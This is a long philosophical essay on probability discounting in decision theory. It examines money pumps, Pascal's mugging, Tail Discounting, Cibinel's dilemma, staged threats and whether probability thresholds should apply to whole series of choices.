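An agent that looked ahead would not buy the contract, because it would see that it was going to cancel, but foresight doesn't protect it from every money pump. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) shows that discounting exposes the agent to a different pump because it violates the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two prospects should survive mixing both with the same third prospect. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that the agent has a ticket with a 1 in 6,000 chance of winning 1,000 units. If the ticket wins, a seller will offer to exchange the prize for a coin flip for 1,000,000 units, and the agent knows that it will accept. Keeping the ticket therefore amounts to a 1 in 12,000 chance of 1,000,000 units, which the agent values at nothing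 because the probability is below its threshold. The seller now offers to withdraw the coin flip for 0.1 units. The agent pays, because it values a 1 in 6,000 chance of 1,000 units at about 0.17 units. It could have had the same chance for free by refusing to pay and then declining the coin flip.

A defender might answer that this option was never open, because the agent would have taken the coin flip. Kosonen replies that the money pump is aimed at the agent's preferences, and that saying they left the agent with nothing better to do doesn't defend them. This seems right if the question is whether the preferences are rational. But it doesn't show that a sure loss of 0.1 units to Pruss's seller is worse than a 63% chance of losing a million to the seller of risks, and most people would prefer the sure loss.

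Pruss, who had been sympathetic to neglecting tiny probabilities, does not think the pump settles the matter, and suggests that the regrets his case produces may be worth accepting. The alternatives have similar problems. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that people whose preferences give rise to the St Petersburg paradox violate a version of the independence axiom for infinitely many possibilities, and Kosonen notes that this makes agents with unbounded utilities vulnerable to money pumps too. The devil who trades away a person's safe year of life in 50,000 steps comes from Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, and his victim does not discount anything. They prove that anyone whose theory keeps betterness transitive must either sometimes give up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, as discounters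 do, or give up any sure thing for a minute chance of something vastly better, as someone who takes all of the devil's trades does. So the existence of a damaging series can't by itself be a reason to prefer maximising expected utility without a bound.

### How likely is the agent to meet such a series?

A defender of separate evaluation can reply that nobody meets a million sincere threateners or a seller with 100,000 risks to unload. This reply is stronger when the threshold is lower. With Buffon's threshold, an agent that accepted one risk a day, each just below the threshold, would have a 63% chance of at least one loss within about 27 years. With Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, an agent that accepted one such risk every second for eighty years would face a total risk of only about 1 in 800,000, so it is in little danger from a series of risks that it faces alone.

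Risks between those two thresholds are common. Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, observes that people routinely reduce or insure against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and regard this as ordinary prudence. The seller's offer is equivalent to an insurance contract in which the agent collects a premium of 1 unit for covering a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss of 1,000,000. An insurance company may sell hundreds of thousands of such policies. If it ignored every risk below Buffon's threshold, it would charge far too little, attract many customers and probably go bankrupt.

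Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, gives a more general reason to doubt that such series are rare. Every decision belongs to some larger series, and Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse agents, thinking about the whole series, would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. Insofar as the series should guide the single choice, the agent should then refuse the seller's first offer as well as his last. This argument is persuasive for risks that can add up within a lifetime, but much less so for probabilities as small as that of the mugger keeping his promise, because events that unlikely would almost certainly never happen in any series a person could live through.

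Appealing to the rarity of people who sell risks is also in some tension with the usual case for discounting, which rests on Pascal's mugging and the St Petersburg game. Those are no more common than sellers of risks, so if a theory of rational choice has to give sensible answers about them, it should give sensible answers about sellers of risks too. Someone who recommends discounting only as a working habit for ordinary life can set all the strange cases aside, but still has to address ordinary cases such as valves and insurance policies.

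The defender can also point out that threats are seldom independent, as with muggers who all rely on the same magic. This gives little protection against a seller, who can choose independent risks or create them with dice. The agent can check that these risks are independent.

Finally, the agent may notice that the risks are adding up. The eleventh deal takes the total risk past Buffon's threshold, and an agent that kept a running total could stop there. But if it compared that total with the threshold, it would be judging the series as a whole and no longer evaluating each deal separately. The seller could also make the series hard to notice by working through many intermediaries, each offering the agent a single deal of a different kind.

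## What does one threatener gain by splitting a threat or a demand?

A threatener with no allies and no collection of independent risks can still split his one threat. He can demand the money in instalments, turn one harm into many different possible harms, or let the harm approach in steps. Instalments gain him nothing from an agent that already ignores his threat, and multiplying the possible harms can make the agent ignore a threat it would otherwise take seriously. Letting the harm approach in steps is much more effective, and can make the agent pay to avoid a risk far below its probability threshold.

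### Paying by instalments

The threatener who wants 1 unit, and threatens a harm of 10¹⁸ units with probability 10⁻¹⁶, could instead demand a thousandth of a unit a day for a thousand days and say that a single missed payment will bring the harm. Refusing still raises the probability of the harm by 10⁻¹⁶. An agent with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignores that increase, so it counts no expected harm from refusing. Paying a thousandth of a unit is still a loss, so the agent refuses the first instalment just as it refused the whole sum.

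Demanding payment in instalments can work against an agent that does count the harm, if the threatener conceals how many instalments there will be. Suppose refusing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 600 units, an expected loss of 0.6. The agent won't pay 1 unit to avoid that. But if the threatener asks for 0.1 and lets the agent believe this is the only payment, the agent pays, and it pays again each time the threatener repeats the demand. After ten payments, the threatener has the full unit. An agent that knew about all ten demands would have refused the first. This method relies only on deceiving the agent about the total, so it works just as well on an agent with no threshold.

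The instalments might instead buy safety a little at a time. Suppose the harm has a 1% chance of happening, and each of 1,000 payments lowers that chance by 1 in 100,000. Under Naive Discounting, the agent compares its threshold with the probability of the harm itself, so it still counts the difference between 1% and 0.999%, and it will pay for it. (Under State Discounting, which ignores improbable states in which a payment would make a difference, it would pay for the whole reduction at once but for none of the instalments, so the threatener would lose everything by splitting.)

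When ten payments remain, the chance of harm is exactly 1 in 10,000, which the agent still counts. One more payment brings it down to 9 in 100,000, which the agent rounds to zero. To the agent, that payment removes all the remaining danger, so it would give ten times as much for it as for any earlier one. It then refuses to make the last nine. The threatener can therefore collect 990 payments at the ordinary price and one at ten times that price, which adds up to what he could have charged for removing the whole risk at once. Kosonen similarly observes that a tiny change in a probability can matter enormously to discounters in general, even though they set out to disregard tiny probabilities.

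### Two hundred different injuries

Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of injuring its operator, divided equally among 200 possible injuries, so that each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. An operator who uses Naive Discounting with Buffon's threshold ignores every one of them, because 1 in 20,000 is half the threshold, and would pay nothing for a safety guard. If the machine instead had a 1% chance of causing one particular injury, the operator would count that risk in full.

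Splitting a risk into many unlikely outcomes helps a manufacturer who wants people to ignore the risk, but it doesn't help a threatener, who wants his threat taken seriously. If he threatens to inflict one of 200 injuries chosen at random, each has only a 0.5% chance of happening. An agent that ignores chances that small will pay him nothing, even if it would have paid to avoid a 1% chance of a broken leg.

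A threatener can even make a threat less effective by adding more harm to it. Suppose there is a 1.5 in 10,000 chance that he will break the agent's leg, which is above the agent's threshold. He then adds that in half of those cases he will break an arm as well. A broken leg alone and a broken leg with a broken arm now each have a probability of 0.75 in 10,000, and the agent ignores both. Kosonen describes a lottery that shows the same problem, using a threshold of 3%. A ticket pays $10 if a number between 1 and 50 comes up, $100 for number 51, and nothing for 52 to 100. The agent ignores the $100 and values the ticket at about $5.05. If the organiser raises the prize for number 50 from $10 to $100, the agent values the ticket at only $5.00, because the chance of $10 has fallen and the chance of $100, now 2%, is still too small to count.

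These cases, like the shuffled pack of cards, are instances of what Kosonen calls the Outcome Individuation Problem. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate it with an offer from the devil of a 1/2 chance of ten happy years. If the agent treats ten happy years as one outcome, it accepts. If it treats each slightly different way those years might go as a separate outcome, the probability of each may fall below the threshold, and then the agent doesn't care whether it gets the offer. Beckstead and Thomas call this second answer "patently incorrect".

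Sorting outcomes by utility, as Kosonen suggests, solves part of the problem. If the 200 injuries are all equally bad, they count as one outcome with a probability of 1%. But injuries are hardly ever exactly equally bad. A 31-millimetre cut is presumably slightly better than a 32-millimetre one, and even a difference that small makes them separate outcomes again.

The agent could also lower its threshold whenever every outcome's probability falls below it. Kosonen points out that this remedy fails for an ideally sharp dart thrown at a board on which every point has a different value. The dart has zero probability of hitting any given point, so no positive threshold is low enough. She allows that such cases may be rare in practice. The remedy also fails in the more ordinary case of the machine, where the operator has a 99% chance of no injury. That outcome is always above the threshold, so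 the operator never has a reason to lower it.

Another possibility is to group the injuries into grades, such as minor and serious. The operator then counts the risk if the grades are broad and ignores it if they are narrow, so whoever draws up the grades can decide whether the risk is counted.

### Tail Discounting

Beckstead and Thomas propose a rule they call tail discounting. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and discards a fixed amount of probability at each end, however many outcomes that probability covers, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as one outcome. Kosonen gives a precise version of the rule.

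Let the outcomes o₁, o₂, … run from worst to best, and let Fᵢ be the probability of getting oᵢ or something earlier in the list, with F₀ = 0. On a line from 0 to 1, outcome oᵢ then occupies the stretch from Fᵢ₋₁ to Fᵢ. Let wᵢ be the length of the part of that stretch that lies between t and 1 − t. The value of the prospect is

EU_tail(X) = [Σ wᵢ · u(oᵢ)] ÷ (1 − 2t)

where t is less than 1/2. An outcome that straddles one of the cut-off points counts in part. If two prospects come out equal, the agent compares their ordinary expected utilities, so the discarded outcomes can still break a tie.

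For the machine, t is 1 in 10,000, the combined probability of the two worst injuries, so the operator ignores those two and keeps the other 198, whose combined probability is 0.99%. The operator also discards 1 in 10,000 from the chance of no injury. Dividing by the remaining probability, 0.9998, leaves the chance of injury at about 0.99%, so nearly all of the original risk still counts. A threatener gets the same result whether he names one injury or 200 that are about equally bad.

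The threat to break an arm as well as a leg no longer backfires. In both versions, the agent discards the worst 1 in 10,000 and is left with a 0.5 in 10,000 chance of a broken leg. The two threats tie, and the tie-break makes the one that includes the arm worse.

An agent that uses Tail Discounting still ignores a single harm if its total probability is small enough. In one of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 1%. One prospect gives a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing. The other gives a 99% chance of $1 and a 1% chance of losing $1,000,000. The agent discards the 1% tail that contains the loss, so it prefers the second prospect for its higher chance of $1, however large the loss is. Tail Discounting prevents a manufacturer from getting the agent to ignore a 1% risk by dividing it among many kinds of injury, but the manufacturer can still do so by dividing it among many separate prospects,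 each with a total risk below t.

### The same problem in banking

Banks face this problem when they measure risk by value at risk. A bank's value at risk at the 95% level is the smallest amount for which the chance of losing more is at most 5%. Suppose a bank lends 100 units to a borrower who has a 4% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. The chance of any loss is below 5%, so the value at risk is 0. A second loan to an unrelated borrower, with the same size and chance of default, also has a value at risk of 0.

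The chance that both borrowers repay is 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16%, so the chance of at least one default is 7.84%. This is above 5%, so the value at risk of the two loans together is 100. If two departments each held one loan and reported separately, neither would report any risk.

Tail Discounting with a 5% threshold gives a similar result. When the bank considers each loan alone, it ignores the 4% chance of default because that falls within the worst 5% of outcomes. When it considers the two loans as one prospect, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%. The bank ignores only the worst 5%, so a 2.84% chance of losing 100 still counts. The rule adds up all the ways a given prospect can turn out badly, but it doesn't specify whether the bank should treat the loans as one prospect or two.

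A bank cannot hide risk in this way if it reports expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. This is 80 for each loan alone and 103.2 for the two together. The combined figure can never exceed the sum of the separate ones, so splitting the loans between departments cannot reduce the reported total. But expected shortfall is calculated from the outcomes that a discounter ignores, so a discounter could hardly adopt it and remain a discounter.

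### Cibinel's dilemma

Small risks disappear when an agent considers them separately, but combining all risks into one prospect, including those unrelated to the threatener, can bring back Pascal's mugging. Suppose the agent already faces a 1% chance of losing 10¹⁸ units from an unrelated cause, and refusing the threatener raises this to 1% plus 10⁻¹⁶. Under Tail Discounting with Buffon's threshold, the agent discards the worst 1 in 10,000. The existing risk more than fills that portion, so the threatener's addition is not discarded. It makes refusing worse by about 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 units, so the agent pays the 1 unit he demands.

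Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that discounters can't avoid this kind of result without facing another problem. Some lotteries consist entirely of improbable outcomes, none of which the agent should ignore, so a discounter needs a procedure for distinguishing these lotteries from the cases the view was meant for. Cibinel argues that any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of orthodox decision theory or leads to cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

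Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, gives a general form of the fanatical verdicts. For illustration, suppose an agent has a chance of just under 1/2 of gaining a million units. It can either take 1 extra unit for certain or raise its chance of the million by 2 in a million, to just over 1/2. An agent that maximises expected value gives up the certain unit, because the increase is worth 2 units. An agent that uses Tail Discounting does the same, because a gain with a probability of about 1/2 is far from the tail. No outcome here is improbable, though the options differ only slightly in the chance of the million. Tarsney thinks that anyone who finds it absurd to give up a sure gain for a tiny chance of a fortune will find this choice absurd too. He also argues that nearly all practical cases take this form. For instance, a voter's candidate already has a moderate chance of winning,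 and the vote raises it slightly.

For threats, how much this matters in practice depends on the harm. Most people already run more than a 1 in 10,000 risk of an early death, so a threat to kill someone may well fall outside the tail that person ignores. That hardly matters if the threat's credibility is 10⁻¹⁶, because nobody would pay a penny to avoid a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of death. The mugging needs an astronomical harm, and Tail Discounting fails only if the agent already gives a probability above t to something at least as bad. Kosonen makes the corresponding point about promises, using a closely related rule. Under that rule, an agent that thinks it has a non-negligible chance of going to Heaven would rarely, if ever, discount a small chance of a great reward. The same would apply to threats against someone who takes Hell seriously.

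The obvious solution is to ignore the background and consider only what the agent's choice would change. State Discounting allows this, but it then requires a way to group states of the world, and the grouping can depend on which options are being compared. Kosonen shows how this dependence produces a cycle. In the example, probabilities below 2% are ignored, a probability of exactly 2% counts, and a machine picks a number from 1 to 100.

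| Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,000 | $10 | $1 |
| 3 to 100 | $0 | $10 | $1 |

- **A or B:** Numbers 1 and 2 give the same results as each other, so they form one state with a probability of 2%. The agent counts it, values A at $20, and prefers it to B.
- **B or C:** Number 1 is now a state of its own with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores it and prefers B's $10 to C's $1.
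- **C or A:** Numbers 1 and 2 give different results under C, so they are separate states of 1% each. The agent ignores both and prefers C's $1 to A's nothing.

A is the same prospect in the first and last comparisons, but comparing it with C splits its 2% chance of $1,000 into two 1% chances, and the agent no longer counts either. A seller could exploit this. An agent that holds A will pay 50 cents to exchange it for C, another 50 cents to exchange C for B, and another 50 cents to exchange B for A, which leaves it holding A again and $1.50 poorer.

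Cibinel argues that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help, because it brings back either the fanatical verdicts or the cycles. He concludes that unless someone finds a general framework that justifies discounting, we must either accept orthodox theory's fanaticism or question whether normative decision theory is viable.

Views other than discounting also face the fanatical side of the dilemma. Tarsney proves that no view can always reject fanaticism about small shifts in probability if it also avoids cycles, respects a minimal dominance principle, and allows that any outcome could be made better or worse. An agent that maximises expected utility with bounded utilities has the same difficulty as one that uses Tail Discounting. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept incomplete preferences, so that in some of these cases an agent neither prefers one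 option nor regards the two as equally good. This would allow a victim to refuse the mugger, but it would not show that paying him was a mistake.

### Threats that arrive in steps

A threatener can also divide the path to a single outcome into steps, each probable enough that the agent won't ignore it. Kosonen's Discounter's Ruin uses prizes instead of threats. An agent with a threshold just below 1% accepts three 1% gambles in turn, staking a cent to win $10, the $10 to win $10,000, and the $10,000 to win $10 million. Kosonen takes this as a reason not to combine discounting with Myopic Choice, the policy of taking whatever looks best now without regard to one's later choices.

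The agent can protect itself here by looking ahead with backward induction, which means working out what it would do at the last choice and reasoning back from there. If it held $10,000, it would take the third gamble. Accepting the second gamble would therefore give it only a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10 million, which it ignores, so it would keep its $10. The first gamble is then a 1% chance of $10 for a cent, and the agent accepts it and stops there.

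This protection is strange, though, because the agent's decision to stake its cent depends on whether the number of gambles is odd or even. If the seller adds a fourth gamble of the same kind, the agent would take the fourth, refuse the third, and take the second. Accepting the first would then lead to a 1 in 10,000 chance of $10,000, so the agent refuses it and stakes nothing.

A threatener might try something similar by haggling. Beckstead and Thomas note that their case of the devil's 50,000 trades has a mirror image with years of suffering. We can construct one by running the trades backwards. The victim starts with a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of 10^50,000 years of suffering. The devil repeatedly offers to divide the number of years by ten in return for a very slightly higher probability. A victim who accepts every time ends up with one year of suffering for certain. An agent with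 Buffon's threshold may accept trades as long as the probability stays below 1 in 10,000, but it refuses the one that would reach that threshold, because a harm it was ignoring would then count.

The threatener does better if each step leads to a new demand. In this invented example, he is sincere and uses a fair draw that the agent can check.

| Stage | Demand | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
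| 1 | 1 unit | 1 in 1,000 chance of going to stage 2 |
| 2 | 10,000 units | 1 in 1,000 chance of going to stage 3 |
| 3 | 100 million units | 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 1 trillion units |

If the draw at any stage favors the agent, the threatener leaves for good. If the agent refuses at every stage, the chance of the harm is one in a billion. An agent with Buffon's threshold would ignore a single, undivided threat with that probability.

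Suppose a short-sighted agent looks only at the next draw and treats the next demand as a loss of 10,000 units. It sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss. The probability is above the threshold and the expected loss is 10 units, so the agent pays the 1 unit.

Looking further ahead doesn't help the agent. At stage 3, refusing would carry an expected loss of a billion units, so the agent would pay the 100 million. At stage 2, refusing would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100 million, an expected loss of 100,000, so it would pay the 10,000. At stage 1, refusing would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 10,000, an expected loss of 10. Tail Discounting lowers that only to about 9, so the agent pays the 1 unit.

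Foresight protects the agent in Discounter's Ruin because it foresees that it would gamble again, and the small chances multiply until their product is small enough to ignore. In the staged threat, the agent foresees that it would pay, so the multiplication stops after one draw, leaving a 1 in 1,000 chance of a definite loss. An agent that disregarded its later choices and looked only at the final harm would do better at the start. It would refuse at stage 1, where the chance of harm is one in a billion, and at stage 2, where it is one in a million. It would pay only if it reached stage 3, and the chance of that is one in a million.

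The threatener in the table demands less than he could. He could demand almost a billion units at stage 3, almost a million at stage 2, and almost 1,000 at stage 1, and an agent that looked ahead would still pay at the start. One thousand units is also the most that an agent with no threshold would pay to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion, so splitting the threat removes all the protection that the threshold gave.

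This also works for threats that don't depend on dice or machinery. Pascal's mugger is improbable because nobody believes in his magic, and drawing lots would not make him more credible, but he can offer tests. Suppose the agent gives his powers a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, and he offers to guess a number that it has picked at random from 1 to 1,000. A real magician would always succeed, while a fraud would succeed once in 1,000 times, so each correct guess multiplies the odds that he is a magician by 1,000. Five correct guesses would raise the probability of magic to about 1 in 11, and the agent would then pay a great deal. Before each guess, the mugger names a price for going away. Every guess has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the agent reasons backwards as before and pays before the first one. A fraud can therefore collect without guessing at all, even though his chance of getting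 all five right is only 1 in 10¹⁵.

If the mugger allows it, the agent could refuse to take part in the test. The threat would then keep its original probability, and the agent could ignore it. But the agent would be turning down free evidence about whether the threat is real, because it knows that it would act on that evidence. Kosonen points out that agents who violate the independence axiom, as discounters do, avoid free information in other cases too.

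The version with draws has no test for the agent to refuse. By its own standards, the agent would do best to decide at the outset to refuse all three demands, since that plan carries only a one-in-a-billion chance of the harm. But if it reaches stage 3, sticking to the plan would mean accepting a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing a trillion units to save 100 million. An agent that considered that choice afresh would give in to the demand.

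## Should the threshold be applied to a whole series of choices?

An agent that judges the seller's 100,000 offers one at a time accepts them all, because it considers each risk negligible. The natural remedy is to judge the offers together. According to Kosonen, the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs's *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016) raised a problem for discounters who make choices at different times. Smith (2016) and Monton (2019) replied that an agent ought to evaluate relevantly similar choices collectively.

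Applying the threshold to the whole series works well against the seller. An agent with Buffon's threshold that judges all 100,000 deals together sees a 63% chance of at least one loss, so it turns the series down. It still accepts ten deals, because their total risk is just below its threshold. It loses 90 units on average from those ten, compared with 900,000 from the whole series.

The result is similar for the million threateners who each demand 0.1 units to remove an expected loss of 1. The agent pays all but a hundred of them. Refusing those hundred saves it 10 units but adds an expected loss of 100, so on average it is again 90 units worse off than if it had paid everyone.

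A discounter that evaluates its choices collectively may still ignore some risk, but the limit on how much it may ignore applies to the whole series instead of to each choice separately. It therefore doesn't become an agent that maximises expected utility. Monton can accept collective evaluation and keep the view he defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. He only has to add that the probability to be discounted is sometimes that of a series of choices.

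Kosonen notes that Smith could also avoid the problem by letting an agent that faces finitely many possible outcomes choose a threshold lower than any of the relevant probabilities. The seller's deals have finitely many outcomes, so Smith's agent may count every one of them. But a single threat from Pascal's mugger also has finitely many outcomes, and an agent that lowered its threshold for him would pay. Smith's rule permits the agent to treat the two cases differently but doesn't give it a reason to do so.

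### A lifetime of crossing the road

The best argument for judging choices together comes from ordinary risks, such as the 8 in a million risk of injury from crossing a road without looking. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold crosses once a day for 60 years, about 21,900 times, and never looks. Its chance of at least one injury is then about 16%. Looking for two seconds every time would have taken about twelve hours in total.

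*Some thoughts on fanaticism* takes a similar view of seat belts. Someone who buckles up for a 500-mile drive may be acting on a general commitment to wearing a seat belt, which reduces a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100, rather than working out the belt's value for that trip. The post uses this against the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill, who point out that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical. It accepts their point, but denies that this makes it intuitive to sacrifice something for a one-in-a-million chance of a very large payoff. If the lifetime risk is what justifies wearing a seat belt, the example doesn't support a gamble that the agent will take only once.

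Buffon's own example is a 56-year-old man who ignores his chance of dying within a day. But if that chance stayed the same for ten years, he would have about a 30% chance of dying in that time, and many men of 56 do plan for that possibility by making a will or insuring their lives. Perhaps they ignore the daily risk only because they can do little about it in a day.

The lifetime view doesn't justify looking at every crossing, though. If looking removes the danger, the agent can cross twelve times without looking at a total risk of 96 in a million, which is below Buffon's threshold. On this view, someone who expects to cross only ten more roads need never look again, even though each crossing is as dangerous for that person as for anyone else and looking takes as long. An agent that maximises expected utility would make the same choice at each crossing whether it had many left or only ten.

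### Thresholds that depend on the length of a life

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives a threshold from the number of gambles an agent can take in its life. It starts from the point that the long-run defence of expected utility fails when probabilities are tiny. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives, and the agent thinks there is a 10⁻²¹ chance that he can and will do it. If the agent accepted one such offer every second for 60 years, it would accept about 1.9 billion, and the chance that even one was fulfilled would be about 2 in a trillion.

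Its first proposal is that an agent may ignore a probability P if

N × P < 1

where N is the number of deals with that probability that the agent can make in its life. N × P is the number of times it should expect such a deal to pay off.

The post illustrates this with an agent that has 1,000 units of time and three kinds of action to choose from.

| Action | Time needed | Chance of paying off | Expected utility each time | Expected payoffs in a lifetime | Lifetime value under the rule |
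|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | astronomically large | about 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

The agent always chooses C. An agent that maximised expected utility would spend its life on B and almost certainly get nothing.

The post concedes that 1 is probably too high a limit, because an agent that used it would not wear a seat belt. A 1 in 100 lifetime risk of a fatal crash gives an expected number of fatal crashes of 0.01, far below the limit. The limit is even harder to defend for risks that come up once. Someone who plans to play Russian roulette once could ignore the risk of dying, because the expected number of deaths is only 1/6.

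The post therefore replaces 1 with an adjustable number R, which reflects how cautious the agent is, and mentions 0.001 as a possible value. When R is that small, N × P almost equals the chance that the event happens at least once in the agent's life, if the deals are independent. The rule then amounts to pooled evaluation with a threshold of R. The threshold for a single deal is R/N, so it falls as the number of deals rises.

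It isn't clear what should determine R. One commenter objected that lowering it until seat belts count and muggers don't is "defining away Pascal's Mugging by fiat". Another replied that the choice need not be arbitrary, because for any agent some threshold produces the best median outcome, the one that half of its possible lives would exceed. Paying muggers makes nearly every possible life worse, but guarding against ordinary risks improves the median outcome because those risks add up.

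The median driver never has a serious crash. If crashes were the only danger in life, wearing a seat belt would make the median outcome slightly worse, because it would be a small nuisance with no benefit. Precautions improve the median outcome only when the agent considers so many kinds of danger together that at least one will probably strike. This proposal therefore depends on pooling different kinds of risk, but it doesn't specify which ones to pool.

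Other commenters objected to the sharp cutoff. Suppose an agent expects to live 80 years, and a nearly infinitely bad disaster happens on average once every 80.01 years. With R = 1, the agent ignores it. If the disaster instead happens once every 79.99 years, the agent devotes its whole life to preventing it. Someone replied that lifespans are uncertain, so the agent's concern should fade gradually as the disaster becomes rarer. But another commenter had already considered a gradual version, in which events expected at least once count in full and events expected fewer than 0.01 times count for nothing. He found that if the disaster is bad enough, this only moves the jump from once in 80 years to once in 8,000.

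Someone could also make money from people who follow the rule. In what one commenter calls the Inverse Lottery, 10,000 people take tickets. One of them, chosen at random, pays $20,000, and the rest receive $1 each, so the organiser makes $10,001 every time. A ticket loses its holder about a dollar on average, but with R = 1, someone who will play 9,999 times in their life may ignore the chance of having to pay, and their expected loss is about $10,000. With R = 0.001, a player may ignore that chance only if they will play nine times or fewer, so their expected loss is at most about $9. The organiser can still profit by finding more players, but whether one player should take the others' losses into account is a different problem.

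A threshold that doesn't depend on the number of choices has the opposite weakness, because the ignored risks can add up. Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, applies Smith's idea to AI agents and ties the cutoff to the probability that the agent's own reasoning or perception is badly defective. For a well-designed system, this might be 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Razdan argues that if a hypothesis is less likely than such a failure, the failure better explains any apparent evidence for it. But a system that made a trillion decisions, each with a neglected risk just below 10⁻¹⁰, should expect about a hundred harms. Razdan leaves threats that arise over long series of decisions to future work.

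### Which choices belong together?

Smith and Monton's reply applies to choices that are "relevantly similar", so its scope depends on which choices count as similar. The lifetime rule in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* groups deals by their probability of loss, so the seller can easily get around it by changing that probability slightly each time. He can give his first deal a 1 in 100,000 chance of a loss, his second a 1 in 100,001 chance, and so on. No two deals then have the same probability, so N is 1 for each, and the agent ignores every risk. After 100,000 deals, its chance of having suffered at least one loss is almost exactly 50%.

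The agent could use broad bands of probability instead, or group its choices by the kind of harm at stake. Neither is enough if there are many kinds of harm, as with the machine that could cause 200 different injuries. A commenter on the same post imagines an unhealthy diet that raises the risk of each of a million diseases by one in a million. An agent that considers the diseases one by one eats badly, even though its risk of getting at least one of them is high.

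Grouping by the agent's action works better here, since all the diseases come from one diet. It works for roads and seat belts too, where the person does much the same thing each time. But it would put road crossings in one group, car journeys in another and faulty wiring in a third, and the agent could ignore a small risk in each. Someone with a thousand such habits, each with a lifetime risk just under 1 in 10,000, would have nearly a 10% chance of being harmed by at least one.

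A discounter has little basis for defending any of these divisions, because its only reason for ignoring a risk is that the probability is small, and that reason applies equally to roads, wiring and strangers with bombs. If two choices are relevantly similar whenever the agent would ignore their risks for the same reason, then all the small risks it runs belong in one group. Varying the deals would no longer help the seller. But "relevantly similar" would then exclude hardly anything, and the agent would have to apply its threshold to most of its choices at once.

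Unlike the seller, a threatener usually wants the agent to group his threats together. An agent that judges them separately will ignore each one and pay him nothing, so if he wants money, he should make them as alike as possible. Variety helps people who want the agent to overlook a danger, such as the seller or a saboteur who would rather cause the harm than be paid.

### Foreseeing the series and keeping to a plan

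To judge a series as a whole, the agent needs some reason to think it is in one. A series is easy to recognize with road crossings, but harder when a seller doesn't mention his other 99,999 offers. Even a modest suspicion is often enough. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance the seller will make all 100,000 offers, and that otherwise he will make only one. A policy of always accepting then carries about a 0.6% chance of at least one loss, which is far above Buffon's threshold, so the agent rejects the policy.

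Making the agent keep to its plan is harder. Suppose it plans to skip looking at the next twelve crossings and to look at all the others. It crosses the first road safely without looking. The risk from that crossing is now zero, because it is over. If the agent then reconsiders the rest of its life, it can skip looking at the next twelve crossings without exceeding the threshold, since their total risk is still only 96 in a million. It can repeat this reasoning every day and never look. Its lifetime risk of injury is then 16%, the same as if it had judged each crossing separately.

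Pooling therefore achieves nothing here unless the agent either counts risks it has already survived or sticks to the plan it made at the start. Both violate what Kosonen calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what may still happen. The difficulty doesn't arise for risks that remain open. A company that has issued ten insurance policies still bears the risk of all ten when it considers an eleventh, so it can add up those risks without counting any that have passed.

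Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, object to norms of rationality that apply to sequences of decisions but not to the individual decisions. In one of their cases, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. At the end of that day, God offers two more days in Heaven for one more in Hell, and repeats the offer every evening. The man accepts each time and spends eternity in Hell. They argue against saying that each decision was rational but the pattern was not, because a norm for patterns would have no power to motivate people, who face individual decisions at particular times. In their view, the man lacks a way to bind himself in advance.

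Their cases mostly involve infinitely many decisions, made by agents they consider rational in every choice. A discounter gets into trouble after a finite number of road crossings, and its critics deny that its individual choices are rational. Still, the point about motivation applies. At the next crossing, an agent with Buffon's threshold weighs two seconds of effort against a risk that it counts as zero. It needs some reason to look now, and having planned to look is a reason only if the agent already cares about keeping to its plans.

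### A money pump with two different choices

The money pump for the independence axiom is a harder test for collective evaluation because it involves only two choices that are not much alike. Suppose the threshold is 1%. The agent first compares a 50% chance of 1,000 units with a sure 100. It then compares the same two options, but this time it will receive the one it chooses only if it wins a draw with a 1.5% chance of success.

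| Prospect | Expected utility | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 for certain | 100 | 100 |
| Draw for the 50% chance: 0.75% chance of 1,000 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Draw for the sure 100: 1.5% chance of 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The agent prefers the gamble when there is no draw, but adding the draw lowers the gamble's chance of paying out to below 1%, so the agent ignores that chance and prefers the smaller prize. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and Kosonen shows that Tail Discounting and State Discounting violate it in the same way.

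A seller can exploit the reversal as follows:

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays 100 if the draw comes up. The seller tells it that, if it wins, he will offer to exchange the 100 for a 50% chance of 1,000. He adds that he will withdraw this later offer now for a fee of 0.1.
2. The agent works backwards. If it won, it would accept the exchange, because it values the gamble at 500 and the sure prize at 100.
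3. Refusing to pay the fee would therefore leave it with a 0.75% chance of 1,000, which it values at 0.
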